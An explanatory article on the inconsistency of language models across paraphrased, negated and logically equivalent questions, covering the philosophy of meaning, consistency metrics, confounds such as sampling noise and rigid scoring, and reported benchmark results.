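# Inconsistency of language models across paraphrased, negated and logically equivalent inputs

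## What would it mean for a model to respond to meaning and not to wording?

Language models often change their answer to a question when only its wording changes. A model may agree that cats are mammals, then answer no when asked whether it is *not* the case that it is *not* true that cats are mammals. The two negations cancel, so the two questions are equivalent and the second answer should also be yes. Gu and Chen (2026) use this example in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* to illustrate an inconsistency that also appears when a question is paraphrased or restated in another logically equivalent form.

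Inconsistency across wordings matters in practice because someone who asks a model a legal or medical question sees only the answer to the wording they used. It also matters in theory, because a model that responds to what a question means should give the same answer to equivalent wordings. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) therefore treats paraphrase as a way to test whether models represent meaning at all. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) report that sceptics point to cases where a superficial change of phrasing makes performance collapse, and conclude that the model had learned familiar patterns rather than the structure of the task.

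That argument needs an account of when two sentences mean the same. There are several candidates, and they disagree.

### Models, prompts and answers

A language model is an artificial neural network, a very large mathematical function with numerical settings that a training procedure adjusts until the function predicts text well. The network takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "To be or not to", a good model gives "be" a high probability. To produce a longer text, a program appends one token to the sequence, feeds it back in, and repeats. The prompt is the text the user supplies at the start, usually a question or an instruction.

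Developers build a chatbot in two stages. They first pretrain a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text and code. The resulting pretrained model, or base model, continues text plausibly but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers then train it on example prompts with suitable responses, and after that on responses that people have ranked, to produce an instruction-tuned model. A result about one kind of model may not hold for the other. The two kinds are also tested differently. Because a pretrained model may continue a question with more questions, testers often give it a sentence with a blank and check which word it makes most probable.

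The network's output is a set of probabilities, and something still has to pick a token. Usually a program draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. The same prompt can then produce different answers with no rewording at all. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature zero the program always takes the most probable one, so the answer ought to be deterministic. (Some models, among them OpenAI's o4-mini, do not let users set the temperature.)

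In practice, a model's output can vary when the same prompt is repeated, even at temperature zero. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions slightly affects the sum, and that order depended on how many users' requests the server was processing together. Once the team removed this dependence, all 1,000 texts were identical. These were long answers, and a one-word answer has far fewer points where two nearly tied tokens could switch places. Still, a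 change of answer between two wordings is evidence about wording only to the extent that answers change more than they would if a single wording were repeated.

### How finely to divide meanings

Take four sentences about an unroofed yard:

- the conditional: "If it is raining, then the ground is wet."
- its rewording: "The ground is wet if it is raining."
- its contrapositive: "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining."
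- an unrelated sentence: "Paris is the capital of France."

If the conditional is true, all four sentences in the list are true. They express anywhere from one to four meanings, depending on which differences between sentences count as differences in meaning (the grain of meaning).

| Grain | Two sentences count as the same when | Which of the four count as the same |
|---|---|---|
| Exact string | every character matches | none |
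| Paraphrase | ordinary speakers accept them as saying the same thing | the conditional and its rewording |
| Structured content | they combine the same parts in the same way | the conditional and its rewording |
| Intension | they are true in the same possible worlds | the conditional, its rewording and its contrapositive |
| Extension | they have the same truth value | all four |

The extension of a name is the object it picks out, and the extension of a sentence is its truth value. Classifying meanings by extension is very coarse, since it allows sentences only two meanings. Gottlob Frege recognized this problem in 1892. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both pick out Venus, but people had to discover that they do, so Frege distinguished an expression's reference from its sense, the way it presents what it refers to. In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024)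 build a test of language models on this distinction.

Intension is finer. The intension of a sentence is the set of possible worlds, or ways things could have been, in which it is true. In some worlds rain wets the ground but the capital of France is Lyon, so the conditional and the sentence about Paris have different intensions. The conditional and its contrapositive have the same intension, because both are false in exactly the worlds where it is raining and the ground is dry. They are also logically equivalent, meaning that their logical form alone guarantees they have the same truth value. Logically equivalent sentences always share an intension, but some sentences share one without being logically equivalent. For example, "You have 40% chances of succeeding" and "You have 60% chances of failing" are true in the same worlds, but this depends on arithmetic and the meaning of "failing"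 as well as on logic.

That pair comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021). People who hear about the 40% are more inclined to expect success than people who hear about the 60%. Belief thus seems to distinguish between contents that are true in exactly the same possible worlds, and a concept that does this is called hyperintensional. Max Cresswell coined the word in 1975 for positions in a sentence where swapping logical equivalents can change the truth value. Seeing appears to work the same way. If a witness watches Mary eat an ice cream but cannot see John, it would be odd to say that the witness also sees that Mary is eating an ice cream and John either is or is not eating chips. Yet the part about John is true either way, so the longer claim is logically equivalent to the shorter one. Two names for the same thing also may not be interchangeable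 in a report of what somebody believes.

Structured propositions are one way to model such fine-grained contents. On this account, the content of "Robin loves Batman" is an ordered list, ⟨Robin, loving, Batman⟩, which differs from ⟨Batman, loving, Robin⟩. The conditional and its rewording combine rain, wet ground and "if" in the same way. The contrapositive adds two negations and swaps rain and wet ground, so it has a different structure even though its intension is the same.

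One grain is finer than another when it draws every distinction the other draws and some more. By that standard, the exact string is the finest in the table and extension is the coarsest, but the grains in between don't form a single ranking. Speakers hear "It's windy and rainy" and "It's rainy and windy" as the same remark, whereas an ordered list can distinguish them. Speakers may also accept a paraphrase that would be false in a few situations where the original is true. Even hyperintensional notions can't all be ranked from fine to coarse. For example, "Lois Lane knows that" and "because" each separate some sentences that the other treats alike.

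An everyday conditional is also not always equivalent to its contrapositive. Logicians often read "if *A*, then *B*" as the material conditional, which is false only when *A* is true and *B* is false, and on that reading the equivalence always holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* counts simplicity and a good fit with mathematical proofs among the merits of this reading, but notes that it misses some ordinary uses of "if". For example, a speaker can sensibly say "If it rained, it did not rain hard", but not the contrapositive, "If it rained hard, it did not rain". The sentence about the wet ground is equivalent to its contrapositive on either reading, but a test that mechanically forms contrapositives from everyday conditionals will produce some pairs that speakers rightly refuse to treat as equivalent.

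The exact-string level in the table involves only wording. A common requirement on theories of content is that they distinguish contents less finely than syntax distinguishes sentences, because we speak of contents partly to capture how different sentences can say the same thing. To respond to meaning, then, a model must treat at least some different strings alike. Philosophers who accept this requirement disagree about how many strings a model should treat alike.

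### A test with two halves

A model tracks a grain of meaning on a given task if its answers stay the same across sentences that are equivalent at that grain, and differ where the sentences are not equivalent and the right answers differ. The first half is invariance and the second is discrimination. In symbols, let *f*(*x*) be the model's answer for a sentence *x*, let *r*(*x*) be the right answer, and let *x* ~ *y* mean that *x* and *y* are equivalent at the grain in question. Then:

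- invariance: if *x* ~ *y*, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*y*);
- discrimination: if not *x* ~ *y*, and *r*(*x*) ≠ *r*(*y*), then *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*y*).

Real models meet these conditions to a degree, and researchers report rates.

The ideas of ignoring changes in wording and responding to changes in meaning both go back to CheckList, a method for testing language software that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted from software engineering in *Beyond Accuracy*. Its invariance tests make edits that should not change the output. Its directional expectation tests make edits that should change the output in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to the end of a tweet addressed to an airline should not make a program rate the tweet's sentiment as more positive. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) credits the invariance tests with formalising the demand for consistency across rewordings.

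CheckList also shows why the definition of discrimination includes the clause about right answers, because whether a change in meaning changes the right answer depends on the task. If a tweet says that its author wants to fly to Cuba, changing "Cuba" to "Canada" changes the meaning but not the sentiment, so a sentiment program should give the same output. But if the task is to say whether two questions are duplicates, and both ask for the population of England, changing "England" to "Turkey" in one of them changes the right answer.

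Testing invariance alone is not enough, because a system that says "yes" to everything is perfectly invariant at every grain in the table. Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, show this with mathematical theorems. They count a model as invariant on a theorem when it gives the same verdict on every equivalent statement of it, so a model that is always wrong qualifies. Their original theorems were all true, so a program that always printed TRUE would have been right every time. They therefore wrote a false version of each of 50 theorems by making a small edit, such as dropping a hypothesis or shifting a boundary by one. On the enlarged set, the program that always prints TRUE gets 50% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true items and on false ones), the same as random guessing.

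Tests that look at something other than answers must also guard against the same degenerate solution. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) studies a model's internal states. It requires the states for two paraphrases to lie close together and the state for a sentence with another meaning to lie apart, because a network that mapped every input to one point would pass a test of closeness alone. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) studies models that score how well a caption fits an image. It measures how much the score changes under paraphrase and, separately, how often the true caption outscores one with an error such as the wrong colour or number.

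Distinguishing sentences that have different right answers is not enough either. A lookup table with an answer for each exact string could do this for every such pair and still give contradictory answers to any pair of paraphrases.

A model can satisfy both invariance and discrimination and still give wrong answers. Ohmer and colleagues illustrate consistency with a model that answers "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German when the correct answer is Rabat. The two answers are consistent, but both are wrong. A system that said "no" to every truth and "yes" to every falsehood would satisfy both invariance and discrimination, because its answers would always depend on truth value, even though they were reversed.

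The question determines how fine a difference between sentences a task can reveal. Whether a sentence is true depends on its extension, and whether it could have been false depends on its intension. Its subject matter depends on something finer than intension, because "If Kennedy was shot, then Kennedy was shot" and Fermat's Last Theorem are both true in every possible world, but only the theorem is about equations. If the task is to count words, only the exact string matters. The conditional about rain has nine words and its rewording has eight, so a model that gave the same count for both would be making a mistake.

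### What a change of answer rules out

A conditional and its contrapositive have the same intension, so a model whose answers on some task depended only on intension would give both the same answer. If a model gives them different answers, its answers don't depend only on intension. They don't depend only on extension either, since sentences with the same intension also have the same truth value. They could still depend only on structured content, because the two sentences differ in structure.

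A flip between the conditional and its light rewording rules out much more, because the two sentences match at every grain in the table except the exact string. None of the content listed in the table can therefore have determined the answer by itself. A flip rules out more when the change in wording is smaller.

All this assumes that the right answer depends only on content, at the level of detail being tested, but often it also depends on wording. An adviser who tells an applicant that the chance of failing is 60%, rather than that the chance of succeeding is 40%, may be hinting that the applicant should not bother, and a listener who takes the hint is responding sensibly to the choice of words. Tests try to make the assumption hold by spelling out the premises and restricting the answers. In one family of questions from Gu and Chen, the model is given the conditional about rain, told that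 it is raining, and asked whether the ground is wet. The right answer is yes, even when the contrapositive replaces the conditional. It becomes no when the question is whether the ground is *not* wet, so the family also tests whether the model changes its answer when the meaning changes.

Even under this assumption, a flipped answer shows only that content at that grain did not determine the answer on its own. The model may still represent the content. Millière and Buckner cite the distinction in cognitive science between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, which other factors can impair. The people who react differently to the 40% and the 60% understand both sentences. It is also disputed whether any single grain could account for all of a model's answers. Passing a test is inconclusive too, because the test covers finitely many wordings and some of them may have appeared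 in the training text.

Failures on logical equivalents therefore call for a different interpretation from failures on light rewordings. A thinker with limited powers can believe a conjunction without making the obvious inference that one of its parts is true, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on hyperintensionality takes such lapses as a reason to draw very fine distinctions between beliefs. Similarly, a model that changes its answer when given the contrapositive might be responding to the meaning of each sentence but missing the inference that connects them. This explanation is much less plausible if the model changes its answer between "If it is raining, then the ground is wet" and "The ground is wet if it is raining", because getting from one to the other takes hardly any inference.

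## How is inconsistency measured, and what can be mistaken for it?

To measure inconsistency, researchers write several wordings of each question, give them all to a model and compare the answers. Suppose a yes-or-no question has five wordings and the right answer is yes. A model answers yes to four of the wordings and no to the fifth. Researchers score results like this in four main ways:

- Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. Five wordings make ten pairs, and six of those pairs match, so agreement is 60%.
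- The share of inconsistent sets is the share of questions that get more than one answer across their wordings. This question counts as inconsistent, and it would count the same if the answers had split three to two.
- All-variants-correct is the share of questions that the model gets right in every wording. One wrong answer out of five is enough to fail this question.
- Paraphrastic consistency is the chance that the model gets two paraphrases of a question both right or both wrong. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) introduced this measure in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*

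When a question has only two possible answers, two wrong answers must be the same, so paraphrastic consistency amounts to pairwise agreement. With more options, the two measures can differ. If the correct answer is A and a model picks B for one wording and C for another, it has changed its answer, but paraphrastic consistency counts the pair as consistent because both answers are wrong.

The share of inconsistent sets depends heavily on how many wordings each set contains. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering any wording of a yes-or-no question correctly, independently of the others. Two wordings will get the same answer 82% of the time, but twelve wordings will all get the same answer only 28% of the time. The same model would therefore look far less consistent in a study with twelve wordings per question than in one with two.

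"Flip rate" also has different definitions in different papers. In *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), it is the share of questions whose answer changes when the prompt is edited. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), it is the share of answers that differ from the most common answer. By Yagubyan's definition, the flip rate in the example with five wordings is 20%, although 40% of the pairs of answers disagree.

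These measures all miss changes in probability that leave the answer the same, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%. Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in short biographies and asked Qwen3-32B whether each person was a professor or a nurse. The swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, but making a biography female cut the odds of "professor" by about 40%. Comparing probabilities catches such shifts, but testers can't do this with models such as Claude, whose probabilities aren't available.

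### How consistency depends on accuracy

Let *t* be the share of a question's paraphrases that the model answers correctly. If a tester draws two paraphrases at random, the model gets both right with probability *t*² and both wrong with probability (1 − *t*)². Paraphrastic consistency is the average of the sum over all questions:

consistency = mean of [*t*² + (1 − *t*)²] = 1 − 2 × mean of [*t*(1 − *t*)]

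Three models can all have 80% accuracy and differ widely on this measure:

- If every question has *t* = 0.8, consistency is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68.
- If half the questions have *t* = 1 and half have *t* = 0.6, consistency is the average of 1 and 0.52, which is 0.76.
- If 80% of the questions have *t* = 1 and the rest have *t* = 0, consistency is 1.

(The question with five wordings also had *t* = 0.8, but its pairwise agreement was 0.6. The formula gives 0.68 because it allows the tester to draw the same wording twice. The difference shrinks as the number of wordings grows.)

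An ordinary benchmark, with one wording per question, would give all three models about the same score. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) criticizes benchmarks because an 80% score does not show whether a model is reliably right on 80% of the questions or makes errors unpredictably across them.

A model's accuracy, *A*, also limits how low its consistency can be. The minimum is 1 − 2*A*(1 − *A*), which occurs when every question has the same *t*. This is 0.5 at 50% accuracy, 0.68 at 80% and 0.905 at 95%. A consistency of 0.905 is the worst possible result for a model with 95% accuracy, but a fairly good one for a model with 80%. To allow for this, Srikanth and colleagues also calculate the share of the variation between right and wrong answers that comes from rewording, which is the mean of *t*(1 − *t*) divided by *A*(1 − *A*). At a consistency of 0.905, this share is 100% for the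 model with 95% accuracy and about 30% for the model with 80%.

The team applied these measures to 1,000 reasoning problems with 7,782 paraphrases written by people. In one group of problems, the model had to judge whether a new piece of information made a conclusion more or less likely. RoBERTa, a 2019 model that the team had trained further on this task, was 84.6% accurate and 90.1% consistent, so rewording accounted for about 38% of the variation in whether its answers were correct. GPT-3 Curie, an early OpenAI model, was almost as consistent, at 88.0%, but its accuracy was only 51.3%, about what guessing would give, so a consistency score means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

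All-variants-correct has the opposite problem, because it mixes the difficulty of the questions with the inconsistency of the answers. Take two invented models, each tested on 100 yes-or-no questions with five wordings per question:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right in all five wordings | 60 | 60 |
| Questions right in four of five wordings | 0 | 40 |
| Questions wrong in all five wordings | 40 | 0 |
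| All-variants-correct | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 92% |
| Inconsistent sets | 0% | 40% |
| Paraphrastic consistency | 1 | 0.87 |

Both models score 60% on all-variants-correct. Model A gives the same answer however a question is worded, so it loses points only on questions it gets wrong in every wording. Model B can answer every question, but for 40 of them it gets one wording wrong. Harder questions would lower model A's score even though it remained perfectly consistent. The gap between accuracy and all-variants-correct is more informative, since it is zero for model A and 32 points for model B.

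A rise in agreement can also mislead. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* reports that answers from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, agreed only 23.8% of the time, rising to 55.9% in a version with about a third of its connections removed (32% sparsity). At some settings, however, the answers became stable because the model consistently gave wrong ones.

### Random sampling

Sampling alone can often make a model's answers differ between wordings. Suppose a model answers yes with probability 0.8 to each of two wordings. If a tester draws one answer to each, the two answers will differ 32% of the time. Testers can measure this noise by repeating each wording several times.

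Setting the temperature to zero takes less computation but is less reliable. The Thinking Machines experiment showed that long answers can vary at that setting because of the load on the server. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports that answers at temperature zero agreed within a day but shifted between days. In one case, nine of ten runs gave the same verdicts on one day, and all three runs gave the opposite answer six days later. A tester who ran the original questions one week and the paraphrases the next could mistake that shift for an effect of wording. The setting also has no effect on some models. Documentation for DeepSeek's reasoning model, quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), states that setting a temperature does nothing but triggers no error, so the tester may never find out.

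Yagubyan measured how much answers vary when the question stays the same. For each of 29 tasks, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared the same two responses 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority. The order of the two responses also varied between repeats, so sampling did not cause all of these flips. The responses were close in quality, which made the choice hard. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the flips but did not eliminate them. At the normal temperature, a majority vote needed 11 repeats on average to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from all 50.

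Average accuracy is a poor guide to sampling noise. *ClosureBench* (2026) tests whether models can reason about when a set of facts is complete. Raising the temperature from zero to one changed overall accuracy by less than a point for four models, but DeepSeek Pro's accuracy fell by 16.3 points on the cases that switch the assumption of completeness.

Repeated runs can show that an apparent effect of wording is mostly noise. Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (2026), had eight small instruction-tuned models sort 4,000 news items into four categories. They ran one original prompt and three rewordings three times each. With the original prompt, Olmo-3-7B gave the same category in all three runs for only 34% of the items. Its low agreement between the original prompt and a rewording, 20% to 35%, therefore seems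 to reflect mostly noise rather than extreme sensitivity to wording. Qwen2.5-7B was stable across the three runs for 97.7% of the items, and its agreement between prompts was 94% to 95%, so rewording had only a small effect on its categories.

Rewording alone seems to change models' outputs by more than sampling noise can account for. Yang and colleagues made four kinds of edits to 100 patient descriptions, such as swapping the patient's gender, and asked Llama-3.1 8B and 70B three yes-or-no questions about treatment. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the output more than resampling did. In 12 of those 14, its effect was not clearly larger than that of a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the text.

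### Paraphrases that shift the meaning

If a paraphrase changes the question's meaning, a changed answer may be correct. The risk of mistaking such a change for inconsistency is greatest with story-like prompts. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) tested eight models on dilemmas in five story framings. At temperature zero, choices were 91.7% to 98.6% stable when the same prompt was repeated, but only 57.4% to 69.2% stable across the framings. Sampling noise can't easily explain such a large gap. But different stories may give a model different reasons for its choice, so these flips are weaker evidence of inconsistency than flips between close paraphrases.

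To catch paraphrases that change the meaning, researchers usually have people check them, and the checkers often reject many. For *Say It Another Way* (2025), annotators checked paraphrases written by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 and accepted between 33% and 92%, depending on the type of rewording and the model that wrote it. They also rejected paraphrases that sounded unrealistic, so not every rejected one had changed the meaning.

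Checkers must also decide what a paraphrase has to preserve. Srikanth and colleagues required only that it keep the situation and the right answer. They accepted "The man saved 10% with a coupon" as a paraphrase of "The man got a discount", although it adds details. They rejected a sentence about two skateboarders re-waxing their boards as a paraphrase of one about them adjusting their wheels. One author checked every paraphrase, and three other people checked a sample of 100. The four agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.81 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Under this standard, if a model's answer changes between two wordings, it is wrong on at least one of them. The change does not show that the model treats synonymous sentences differently, because the two wordings need not be synonymous.

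Paraphrases that change very little create the opposite bias. A test that uses only such paraphrases can make a model look more consistent than it would be with human users. In three of the four groups of problems, RoBERTa was more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on human-written ones. The machine-written versions stayed closer to the original words and sentence structure.

Measured inconsistency also depends on how much of the text is reworded. Yang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether patients could manage at home, and used GPT-5.2 to reword the patient descriptions. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer in 6% of cases when 5% of the tokens were changed, and in 14% when 60% were changed. The model may be sensitive to the number of changed words, or heavier rewording may change the meaning more often. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that even a small change in a clinical text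 can alter its emphasis.

This is also a problem for tests of discrimination, where the edit is supposed to change the meaning. Swapping the patient's gender changed the answers of an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate it) on 14.9% of medical exam questions. Paraphrasing one sentence without changing the gender changed 14.1% of its answers, so the first figure is not by itself evidence of gender bias. For a 70B model the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. To attribute flips to a change in meaning, a tester has to compare them with flips from paraphrases that change about as much of the text.

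### Replies that change form

A reworded prompt can leave a model's answer intact but change how the model presents it. *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse* (Liu and Meng, 2026) tested five compact models from 2025 on 150 queries, each with five rewordings, at temperature zero. The models often replied in conversational prose to rewordings of queries that asked for a bare label or a single choice. Only about 22% of the replies to the rewordings contained the correct label as a whole word, and about 78% fell outside the set of permitted answers. The type of task predicted this failure better than the choice of model did.

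A program that looks for an exact label would score those replies as wrong or changed, but it can't determine whether a prose reply gives the right answer in other words, a wrong answer, or no answer. So those replies don't show that the models changed their answers to 78% of the queries.

Maiti and Chowdhury measured changes in a model's answers separately from changes in their format. Their prompts asked for a news article's category and some words copied from the article, all in JSON, a text format that programs can read. Qwen2.5-7B produced usable JSON in 98.6% of its replies to the original prompt but in only 31.2% of its replies to one of the rewordings. Its categories for the two prompts still agreed 94.1% of the time. In one example, the model correctly chose "Sports" under both prompts but left out the brackets around a list. Scoring only valid JSON as correct would have made the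 model's classifications look far less consistent than they were.

Failure to return JSON in the requested format is serious for software that needs it, and it means the model did not follow an instruction. But it gives little reason to think that the model interpreted the news article differently. The remedy is to score format compliance and interpretation of the article separately.

### Rigid answer matching

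In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the prompt sensitivity found in earlier studies came from the scoring. They tested seven instruction-tuned models: four open ones with 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered questions from five or six benchmarks in 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions, option labels and requested answer format. The team then compared conventional scoring rules with a judge, itself a language model (usually Gemini 2.0 Flash), that received the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer.

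Conventional scoring rules can misjudge a model's answers. For multiple-choice questions, the rule compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the options. One template told the model to reply "I have chosen option" followed by its choice. A model that follows this instruction starts with "I", so the probabilities of the options at the start of the reply may be a poor guide to its eventual answer. For questions about stories, the rule counted the words that an answer shared with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" got only half credit against "50 years".

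The scoring method made a large difference. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the conventional rule ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the LLM judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between rankings under different templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. On mathematics problems, where the conventional rule already recognized equivalent expressions, the judge made almost no difference. The large swings appeared where the rules were crude, which supports the team's diagnosis.

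LLM judges can make mistakes, and Yagubyan found that they can be erratic. But the judges in that study had to choose between two good responses, which is harder than checking a reply against a known answer. In Hua and colleagues' study, three human annotators marked 3,600 of the replies, and the LLM judge's decisions agreed closely with theirs (kappa of 0.92). Agreement was weaker for questions about stories (0.67).

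The objection is convincing against studies that infer inconsistency from swings in accuracy under crude scoring, but it does not show that models answer individual questions consistently. Annotators marked only 73% of the questions as right in all 12 templates or wrong in all 12, and only 52% on GPQA Diamond. This is a demanding test because a question fails if even one of its 12 marks differs, so most pairs of answers to the same question may still have matched. But even for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, where average accuracy hardly changed, 14% of the sampled questions were right in some templates and wrong in others. Average accuracy can stay level while answers change, because switching templates can correct some answers and make an equal number of others wrong.

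The templates also did not change the wording of the questions, although the mathematics templates came with different worked examples. Hua and colleagues therefore tested whether models handle different instructions around the same question, and their results don't show how often an answer changes when someone rewords the question.

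## How often does a paraphrase change the answer?

In published tests, rewording changed the answers to between about 2% and almost half of the questions, depending on the models, the questions and the measure. A low figure is not always a good sign, because some of the most consistent models in these tests seem to have picked the same option regardless of the question or declined to answer almost everything.

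### Filling in blanks

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) introduced ParaRel, a benchmark that tests whether rewording a sentence changes the facts a pretrained model produces. They tested seven versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, models from 2018 and 2019 that learn by filling in hidden words rather than by predicting the next word. This training suits them to cloze queries, which are sentences with a blank to fill. For example, a model should give the same television network for "*Homeland* originally aired on ___" and "*Homeland* premiered on ___".

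ParaRel has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as a show and its first network or a country and its capital. Each relation has 2 to 20 patterns. In 31 of the relations, a subject has only one right answer, and ParaRel measures consistency on these as how often a model gives the same answer to two patterns about the same subject. The other seven, such as which countries share a border, allow several right answers, so two different answers can both be correct.

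A model of this kind may fill the blank with any word that makes a plausible sentence, such as "tv" when asked where a show aired. The team therefore limited the models to a list of possible answers for each relation, such as cities for birthplaces. This makes the task easier, so agreement would probably be lower without the list. Graduate students also compared 156 pairs of sentences built from the patterns and accepted 95.5% as paraphrases.

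BERT-large was the most consistent of the seven models, but its answers to two patterns agreed only 61.1% of the time. It was 48.1% accurate on the original patterns and got 29.5% of the facts right in every pattern. For comparison, a program that always gave the most common answer for a relation was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate.

For example, BERT-large correctly completed a sentence saying that the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw was born in Amsterdam, but in paraphrases it called him "native to" Madagascar and a "Luxembourg-born person". ParaRel accepts loose paraphrases, and a person can be born in one place and be native to another, but this is unlikely to explain the answer "Madagascar". BERT-large was consistent but wrong about Yahoo! Messenger, naming Microsoft as the developer in three different patterns.

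Consistency varied widely between relations. BERT-large was 92% consistent on capitals but only 44% consistent on who owns what. For facts it got right with at least one pattern, 65.2% of its answer pairs agreed, compared with 48.1% for facts it never got right.

### Answers in the model's own words

Chatbots don't choose from a list of permitted answers. In July 2026, *Same Question, Different Answers* tested 13 models that answered freely: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, two Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5 7B, and six sizes of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The questions came from four benchmarks. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and TruthfulQA asks questions that tempt people to repeat popular misconceptions. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, and MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems.

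The team took several steps to keep the paraphrases faithful:

1. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote each question, following a tip such as "reorder the clauses" or a tone such as formal or casual.
2. A program discarded any version that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, since it would test very little.
3. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether the new version asked for exactly the same thing.
4. A smaller model checked that each version of the question implied the other.

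Five people then judged about 1,250 of the pairs. Their judgments matched the filter's output for 98.0% of the TruthfulQA pairs but only 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs.

Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points between the original wordings and the paraphrases, and never by more than 7.3. Results for individual questions were much less stable. The team labelled each answer to a factual question as correct, incorrect or not attempted, then compared the label for the original wording with the most common label across the wordings. The two differed for up to 23% of questions.

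Average accuracy can hide these changes, as it did for Qwen3 1.7B. The model answered 65 of 385 TruthfulQA questions correctly in their original wording. When scored by its majority result across the wordings, it was no longer correct on 22 of those but was correct on 22 others, so its accuracy stayed at 16.9%. On another 45 questions, it switched between a wrong answer and no answer.

The study also compares the questions that a model got right in every wording with those it got right in at least one. On TruthfulQA the two figures are far apart:

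| Model | Right in original wording | Right on average | Right in every wording | Right in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.2% | 61.3% | 44.1% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 55.8% | 40.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 35.7% | 38.6% | 16.9% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.8% | 29.6% | 13.1% | 51.0% |

This gap tends to grow with the number of wordings, as does the share of inconsistent sets. The team goes further and interprets a correct answer to any wording as a sign that the model has knowledge it can't reliably retrieve.

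Some of the study's figures also conflict. In its main results, 21% of sets are inconsistent for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, but the table above implies at least 27%, because the model answered that share of questions correctly in some wordings but not in others. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the share of questions answered correctly in every wording is 70.0% in one place and 87.2% in another. The highest reported share of inconsistent sets, 47.6% for Qwen3 0.6B on GSM8K, is therefore only a rough guide.

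Faulty paraphrases probably account for some of the changes in the strongest models' answers. The team repeated the GSM8K analysis using only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted. The share of questions where the answer to the original wording differed from the majority answer fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 mini. For Llama 3 8B, it fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%. The team concludes that stricter filtering does not change its findings. That seems right for the weaker models, but for the two versions of GPT-4.1, a third to a half of the apparent inconsistency disappeared.

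Labeling answers only as right or wrong also misses changes from one wrong answer to another. The team found that Qwen3 0.6B gave different numbers for two wordings of a GSM8K problem 42% of the time, while one answer was right and the other wrong 23% of the time. For GPT-4.1, which made few errors, the figures were 10% and 8%.

A model can look consistent because it often declines to answer. On SimpleQA, Qwen2.5 7B had a disagreement rate of 1.8%, compared with 13.9% for GPT-4.1. But Qwen2.5 7B declined to answer 97% of the questions and got 0.4% of them right, while GPT-4.1 attempted most of them and got 38.3% right.

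### Using paraphrases to get better answers

If a model often gets a question right when it is worded differently, rewording the question might help. The same team tried this on SimpleQA with a method called self-paraphrasing, in which the model writes several paraphrases of the question and then gives a single answer with all of them in its context.

Six of the seven models got more questions right this way, which the study presents as an improvement. But five of the seven added more wrong answers than right ones, because they declined less often. GPT-3.5 Turbo's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Qwen2.5 7B's right answers rose by 0.6 points and its wrong answers by 19.4. These models mostly guessed more, which will produce a few extra right answers whether or not the paraphrases help.

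GPT-4.1 did benefit, with right answers rising from 39.4% to 41.8% and almost no increase in wrong answers. GPT-4o became more cautious and gave fewer answers, both right and wrong.

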